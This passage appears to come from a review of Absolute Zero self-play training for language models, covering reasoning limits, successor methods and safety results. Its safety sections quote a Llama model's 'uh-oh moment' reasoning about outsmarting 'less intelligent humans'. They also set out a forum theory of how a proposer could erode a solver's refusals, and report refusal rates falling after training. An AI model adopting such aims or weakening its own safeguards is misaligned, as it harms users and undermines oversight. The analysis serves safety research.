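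Chae and colleagues suggest that AZR preserves a model's range of solutions better than standard RLVR does. But their pass@k curves show only AZR and its starting models, so the comparison with RLVR relies on Yue and colleagues' results, which came from other models and training data.

They also tracked entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy fell during AZR training, as it does in ordinary RLVR, so the models explored fewer alternatives. That fits the idea that AZR mostly makes models more reliable at producing solutions the base model could already find.

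### Does the base model set a hard limit?

Chae and colleagues go further and offer a proof that AZR can never exceed its base model. It concerns the model's support, meaning the set of answers to which it gives a probability above zero. They describe each update as a reweighting,

π_new(y|x) = π_old(y|x) · w(y, x) / Z(x),

where π(y|x) is the probability of answer y to question x, w depends on the rewards, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If an answer starts with probability zero, multiplying by w leaves it at zero, however long training goes on.

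The algebra is correct, but it rules out almost nothing, because a language model gives every possible next token some probability, however small. Every correct answer within the length limit therefore starts with a probability above zero. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which the proof builds on, makes the same point in its current version.

Chae and colleagues also give a version for answers that are merely very unlikely, with probability below a small threshold. The combined probability of these answers can grow by at most a constant factor C in a single update, and they infer that it stays negligible. But AZR takes 500 steps, so even if C were only 1.05, compounding could increase the combined probability about 40-billion-fold.

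The formula also treats answers as separate entries in a list, each with its own weight. In a neural network, all answers depend on the same parameters, so training on one changes the probability of others. AZR relies on this because it never attempts an AIME question in training, so any improvement on AIME has to come from parameters that changed while it was solving Python puzzles.

Which solutions a model will find in a realistic number of attempts remains an empirical question. *The Invisible Leash* counts the questions that a model solves at least once before and after RLVR, given up to thousands of attempts. ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model trained with unusually long reinforcement learning, solved 2,388 questions both before and after, 175 only before and 48 only after. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a question that a model solves on average once in 8,192 attempts has only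 a 63% chance of being solved in a given run of 8,192. Still, every model in the comparison lost more questions than it gained.

This kind of training can still be useful because it can make a model much more likely to answer correctly on the first try, whether or not that counts as new reasoning. In the same data, an earlier ProRL model solved 96% of problems in a hard graph-colouring task in one attempt, against 12% for its starting model. With 2,048 attempts, both models solved every problem.

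Wu, Xuan and colleagues did not test AZR, and Chae and colleagues report overall curves but do not count gains and losses question by question. The limit is therefore unproven for AZR, though it is a reasonable guess based on similar methods and one small direct test.

### Is the proposer the critical part?

Despite this limit, Chae and colleagues call the proposer the critical component of AZR. They took 800 deduction puzzles from different stages of training and had AZR-Coder-7B and its starting model attempt each one eight times. Puzzles from later in training were harder, and AZR-Coder-7B varied the length of its answers with difficulty more than the starting model did.

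This shows that the curriculum got harder, but not that the harder curriculum caused the gains. Changing the proposer's reward made little difference in their own runs, and in the original ablation most of the gain remained when the proposer was untrained. A supply of varied puzzles may well be essential, but the evidence that the proposer must be trained to supply them is weak.

Wingard's small replication is weak evidence on this question. It was a team project for ARENA, a training course in AI safety, and the model gained about 10 points on held-out number puzzles. But the proposer got the format wrong for most of the run, and whenever that happened, according to Wingard, the solver practised on puzzles prepared in advance. Accuracy dropped when the proposer started getting the format right. Most of the gain therefore probably came from ordinary RLVR on a fixed kind of puzzle rather than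 from self-play.

The team had hoped to try a model outside the Qwen family but ran out of time. Chae and colleagues also used only Qwen models, and no fuller independent replication of AZR on another family seems to have appeared. The Llama run in *Absolute Zero* is still the main evidence on how AZR performs outside the Qwen family.

### Successors that change one part

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains two copies of a base model separately, one to write questions and the other to solve them. It treats the solver's most common answer as correct instead of checking answers with a Python interpreter. This lets self-play work directly on mathematics, where running a program may not settle the answer, but it can also reward a wrong answer that the solver gives often. Qwen3-4B-Base improved by 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 in general reasoning.

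These gains are hard to interpret when the base model is Qwen. In *Spurious Rewards*, rewarding the majority answer raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 27.1 points, almost as much as rewarding the correct answer did. There is better evidence for self-play from OctoThinker-3B, a non-Qwen model, which gained 3.65 points in general reasoning after three rounds of R-Zero.

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter checker instead. The proposer writes a formal specification, a mathematical statement of what a program must do for every allowed input. The solver writes a program in Rust and a proof, and a tool called Verus checks that the program meets the specification. Verus sometimes rejects a correct program but, by design, never accepts a wrong one, whereas AZR's induction check can pass a wrong program because it covers only a handful of inputs.

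They started from a 3B Qwen2.5-Coder model and a set of specifications derived from human-written problems, so this is not a "zero data" method. These are the single-attempt scores on a version of MBPP adapted for Verus:

| Training | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Seed problems only, no new proposals | 11.0 |
| Full method | 25.3 |
| Without checking solutions | 11.3 |
| Without difficulty labels for the proposer | 23.0 |
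| Same examples in the proposer's prompt every time | 20.3 |

New problems more than doubled the score, but almost all of that benefit disappeared when the solver also trained on unchecked answers. The proposer's parameters never change in this system, and it adapts through the examples in its prompt. Refreshing those examples helped more than telling the proposer how hard they were. Similarly, in AZR's ablation, removing past examples hurt performance more than leaving the proposer untrained.

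Wilf and colleagues also ran something close to a comparison that *Absolute Zero* lacks, between self-play and training on puzzles written all at once. With 1,000 new problems in total, a single round of proposing and training scored 21.0% on their main benchmark, while spreading the problems over five rounds scored 42.3%. This favours self-play over a fixed problem set, but much of the advantage could come from giving the solver more rounds of practice, because repeated rounds of training on the seed problems alone reached 34.5% on the same benchmark.

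In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (June 2026), Wolf, Watts and colleagues studied the proposer alone. They trained a model to write AZR-style induction puzzles that a particular 3B solver would get right in one to three of eight attempts. Before training, 10.1% of its puzzles met that target. Rewarding the model based on the solver's actual attempts, much as AZR does, raised the share to 14.0%. That is a small improvement for more than 53,000 attempts, and it may help explain why proposer training adds so little to AZR.

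Their own method, PROPEL, reached 20.0% with less than half as many attempts. It uses a small classifier that predicts a puzzle's difficulty from a language model's internal activity, so the solver doesn't have to run during training. But the puzzles became much less varied. About 74% were on sorting and ordering, up from 32% before training. The solver's parameters stayed fixed, so the experiment does not show whether a model would learn more from these puzzles than from the easier, more varied ones.

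## From the "uh-oh moment" to measured losses of safety, 2025 to 2026

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao and colleagues report "several instances" of worrying reasoning from the AZR version of Llama-3.1-8B, which they call the "uh-oh moment". In the one example they print, from training step 132, the model calls for an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted Python function" that will baffle "machine learning models such as Snippi" as well as "your peers". The stated aim is to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", and the passage ends, "This is for the brains behind the future."

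Zhao and colleagues call the reasoning "potentially unsafe" and ask other researchers to look into it. They conclude that AZR needs fewer people to write training tasks but still needs people to oversee it. One limitation they list is that they did not work out how to manage a self-improving system safely.

### Early reactions

A user called alapmi quoted the passage on the Effective Altruism Forum, where nobody commented. The same post started a discussion on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, under the title *Absolute Zero: Alpha Zero for LLM*. In it, alapmi wondered whether existing proposals for keeping AI in check would still work with AZR, a broader question than whether one Llama model had said something sinister. In most reinforcement learning, developers choose the tasks and can adjust them if the model learns something unwanted, but AZR gives up much of that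 control.

One commenter thought it "very problematic" to give an AI so much control over its own training. Another disagreed about the cause, arguing that all current reinforcement learning makes models less well behaved by default because they learn from a reward signal instead of human data, and that it matters little who writes the tasks. This second commenter expected methods that monitor a model from the outside, without trusting it, to work about as well on AZR as on other models.

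A third commenter described how AZR might cause emergent misalignment. Researchers had already found this effect in models trained to write insecure code, which can then behave badly in unrelated conversations. AZR's proposer might learn to propose tasks that are hard because the solver is averse to them. Training on those tasks would then reduce that aversion, and the bad behaviour might spread.

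AZR's reward would allow this. A refusal counts as a failure, so a task that the solver refused in seven of eight attempts and solved in the other would earn the proposer the maximum reward. But the solver would already need some tendency to refuse, and Zhao and colleagues do not report any tasks of this kind. The later safety tests suggest that a model can also lose refusals without such tasks.

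### What the model had been asked to do

The passage looks less sinister next to the instructions that AZR gives its proposer. For deduction tasks, the proposer must write a program that takes deep reasoning "to deduce the output from the input". The prompt describes the puzzle as "meant to be an I.Q. test" for a "test subject", who will have to find the output. The proposer must also plan how the program will be challenging and creative.

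The Llama passage describes a function for which it is extremely difficult "to deduce the output from the input", a phrase that repeats the prompt word for word. The model was therefore almost certainly acting as proposer on a deduction task, a role in which the assignment is to outsmart whoever attempts the puzzle.

In their main text, Zhao and colleagues quote only the last two sentences, so "all these groups" seems to refer to machines and humans in general. In the full passage, it refers to the models and peers who are supposed to find the function puzzling. The passage is also written as an instruction ("Design an ..."), much like the prompt, and not as a statement of what the model wants.

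Another proposal printed in the paper supports this reading. Its reasoning begins with the requirement that the problem need "deep algorithmic reasoning" and "long multi step reasoning", both phrases from the prompt. AZR proposers evidently tend to restate their instructions before writing a program.

The model was most likely restating its task in an overexcited style, though this is an inference and doesn't account for everything. The prompt contains nothing about humans being less intelligent or about the future. The idea of ranking people and machines may have come from "I.Q. test", but the model added the insult. The same Llama model also produced strange text elsewhere. In one example, it wrote that a variable contains "codecandide", a word that appears nowhere in the program, and still gave the right answer.

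One printed example cannot show whether AZR training made such passages more common. Zhao and colleagues say the passages appear "occasionally" but give no rate, and they do not report what the untrained Llama model writes given the same prompt. A small experiment could compare the two models on that prompt, with and without the words "test subject" and "I.Q. test". If the untrained model wrote similar passages about as often, self-play would not be the cause.

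### Safety tests before and after AZR

In September 2025 a separate team, Shao, Ren and colleagues, measured how AZR models respond to harmful requests as part of *Your Agent May Misevolve*, a study of several kinds of self-improving AI system. (The lead author is not the Shao of *Spurious Rewards*.) They compared the four released AZR models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, all based on Qwen2.5, with their respective starting models.

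HarmBench has 400 harmful requests, HEx-PHI has 300 and SALAD-Bench has about 21,300. For these three benchmarks, the safe rate is the percentage of answers that an automated judge did not count as harmful. The team also measured how often the Coder models refused the 160 requests for malicious code in RedCode-Gen.

| AZR model | HarmBench, safe (%) | HEx-PHI, safe (%) | SALAD-Bench, safe (%) | RedCode-Gen, refused (%) |
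|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Base-14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Coder-7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coder-14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 scores fell. The smallest drop, 2.7 points on HEx-PHI, amounts to eight requests and could be due to chance. But even the smallest drop on SALAD-Bench means over 1,200 more harmful answers.

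The most dramatic change is on RedCode-Gen, where the 7B Coder model refused 50 of the 160 requests before AZR training and only one afterwards. These requests ask the model to write a function, which AZR had just rewarded it for doing over hundreds of steps, so it may simply have learned to answer any such request with code. The judge counted any code as a failure to refuse, even if it was irrelevant or didn't work, so the result doesn't show that the model became good at writing malware.

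The safe rates have a similar problem. AZR starts from base models, which have not had the usual training to be helpful and harmless assistants, so some of their "safe" answers may have been safe only because they were confused or incomplete. On HEx-PHI, the judge scored answers from 1 to 5, and every answer below 5 counted as safe, including some that contained prohibited material but did not fully do what the user wanted. If AZR training made a model better at following instructions, its safe rate could fall even if it refused just as often.

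Shao and colleagues also retrained the two 7B models for 200 steps and ran HarmBench every 10 steps. Safety declined gradually, so a fluke in the released models is unlikely to explain the loss. They stress that safety declined even when the self-made training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. This suggests that the distasteful tasks proposed in the forum theory aren't necessary for the decline.

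A short round of safety training after AZR raised AZR-Base-7B's share of safe answers on HarmBench from 59.5% to 62.75%, compared with 64.0% before AZR. The model recovered 13 of the 18 safe answers it had lost.

### Models that started out refusing

Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, avoided the problem with base models by starting from three small models that already had assistant training and refused nearly all harmful requests: Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They trained each one for 500 steps with AZR and, separately, with EVOL-RL, another method that trains a model without human-written answers. They then measured refusals on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests.

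Under both methods, refusal rates fell from 96–99% to about 70–75%, and most of the loss came in the first 200 steps. Liu and colleagues give exact figures for EVOL-RL:

- Qwen fell from 99.04% to 69.85%.
- Gemma fell from 98.65% to 75.38%.
- Llama fell from 96.22% to 72.13%.

These models had clearly been refusing harmful requests before, so confused answers cannot explain the drop. A model that had refused almost every harmful request now complied with more than a quarter.

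Their remedy is to find the parts of the network that produce refusals and hold them roughly in place during training. They use transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that translate a layer's activity into a large number of features, only a few of them active at a time. Each feature f gets a score for how much it contributes to refusing a prompt x:

α = f · ∂ log π(refusal | x) / ∂f.

Each feature's score is its activity multiplied by how much a small increase in that activity would raise the log-probability of a refusal. Liu and colleagues calculated the scores on three collections of harmful prompts and kept the features that mattered in all three. They call these features, between 1.2% and 1.8% of the total, the safety circuit.

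To test whether the circuit affects refusals, they switched it off in the Llama model, and the refusal rate fell from 96.2% to 48.7%. Changing equally large random sets of features had no consistent effect. The circuit therefore has a large effect on refusals, but the model still refused almost half of the requests without it, so other parts of the network contribute too.

During training, the model then maximizes

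L_task − λ · L_anchor,

where L_task is the usual objective and L_anchor measures how far the circuit's activity has moved from its original pattern. A larger λ holds the circuit more firmly. With this penalty, refusal rates stayed above 95% under both methods, and the models gained about as much on reasoning tests as they did without it. A more conventional remedy, a second model that penalizes unsafe answers, preserved less safety and also reduced the reasoning gains.

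The penalty also held up in a larger model and a much longer run:

| Model and training length | Refusals without anchoring (%) | Refusals with anchoring (%) | Reasoning score without → with anchoring (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT, 500 steps | 69.85 | 98.47 | 64.72 → 64.58 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT, 5,000 steps | 61.24 | 95.81 | 45.82 → 45.37 |

Anchoring can also make the model refuse harmless requests if λ is too high. Liu and colleagues say that their setting kept such refusals below 18%, but an assistant with a rate near that limit would be irritating to use.

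They also prove that if L_anchor stays below ε, the average probability of refusing changes by at most C√ε, where C is a constant. The proof assumes that refusals depend mainly on the safety circuit. The model's behaviour with the circuit switched off suggests this is only partly true, so the good results with anchoring are better evidence than the theorem.

The paper gives λ as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another, although its own tests on Llama found a refusal rate of only about 90% when λ is 0.5. It also reports exactly 69.85% for two different models, which is not a possible score for one pass through 520 requests (363 refusals would be 69.81% and 364 would be 70%). The figures may be averages over several runs. The overall drop is too large for these inconsistencies to explain, but the exact numbers call for some caution until someone repeats the experiment.

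### Is self-play to blame?

Self-play may have little to do with these losses. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) found that ordinary, harmless training in mathematical or coding reasoning also weakens refusals, and that including as few as 50 safety examples in the training data largely restores them. AZR might therefore be no more dangerous than the methods it was meant to replace.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to train the same starting model on human-written problems for the same number of steps and then run the same safety tests. Neither Shao and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues include this comparison in their main experiments. A rough version would need no new training, because SimpleRL-Zoo and Open-Reasoner-Zero share AZR-Base-7B's starting model. If their safe rates on HarmBench were also around 60%, there would be little reason to single out self-play.

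The existing evidence suggests a general cause. In Liu's experiments, EVOL-RL reduced safety about as much as AZR did, so the loss does not depend on AZR's proposer-solver setup. Shao and colleagues found an even larger loss in a coding agent whose parameters never changed. When they gave it notes from its earlier, harmless software tasks, its refusal rate on RedCode-Gen fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. A strong focus on completing tasks may be enough to weaken refusals, wherever the tasks come from.

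AZR could still be harder to make safe in practice, because it has no fixed problem set into which a developer can mix safety examples before training starts. The developer would instead have to add a separate source of safety training, repair the model afterwards, or use a constraint such as anchoring.

Lost refusals are also a different problem from the one the "uh-oh moment" seemed to reveal. The Llama passage was alarming because it sounded like a model with its own plans against people. The safety tests measure whether a model helps someone who asks for something harmful, which it can do without hostile aims. If anything, the trained models became too willing to follow instructions. None of these tests of AZR checked for hostile intent, which would require giving a model ordinary tasks and seeing whether it deceives or works against its users. They also did not include the AZR version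 of Llama-3.1-8B, the model that wrote the passage.
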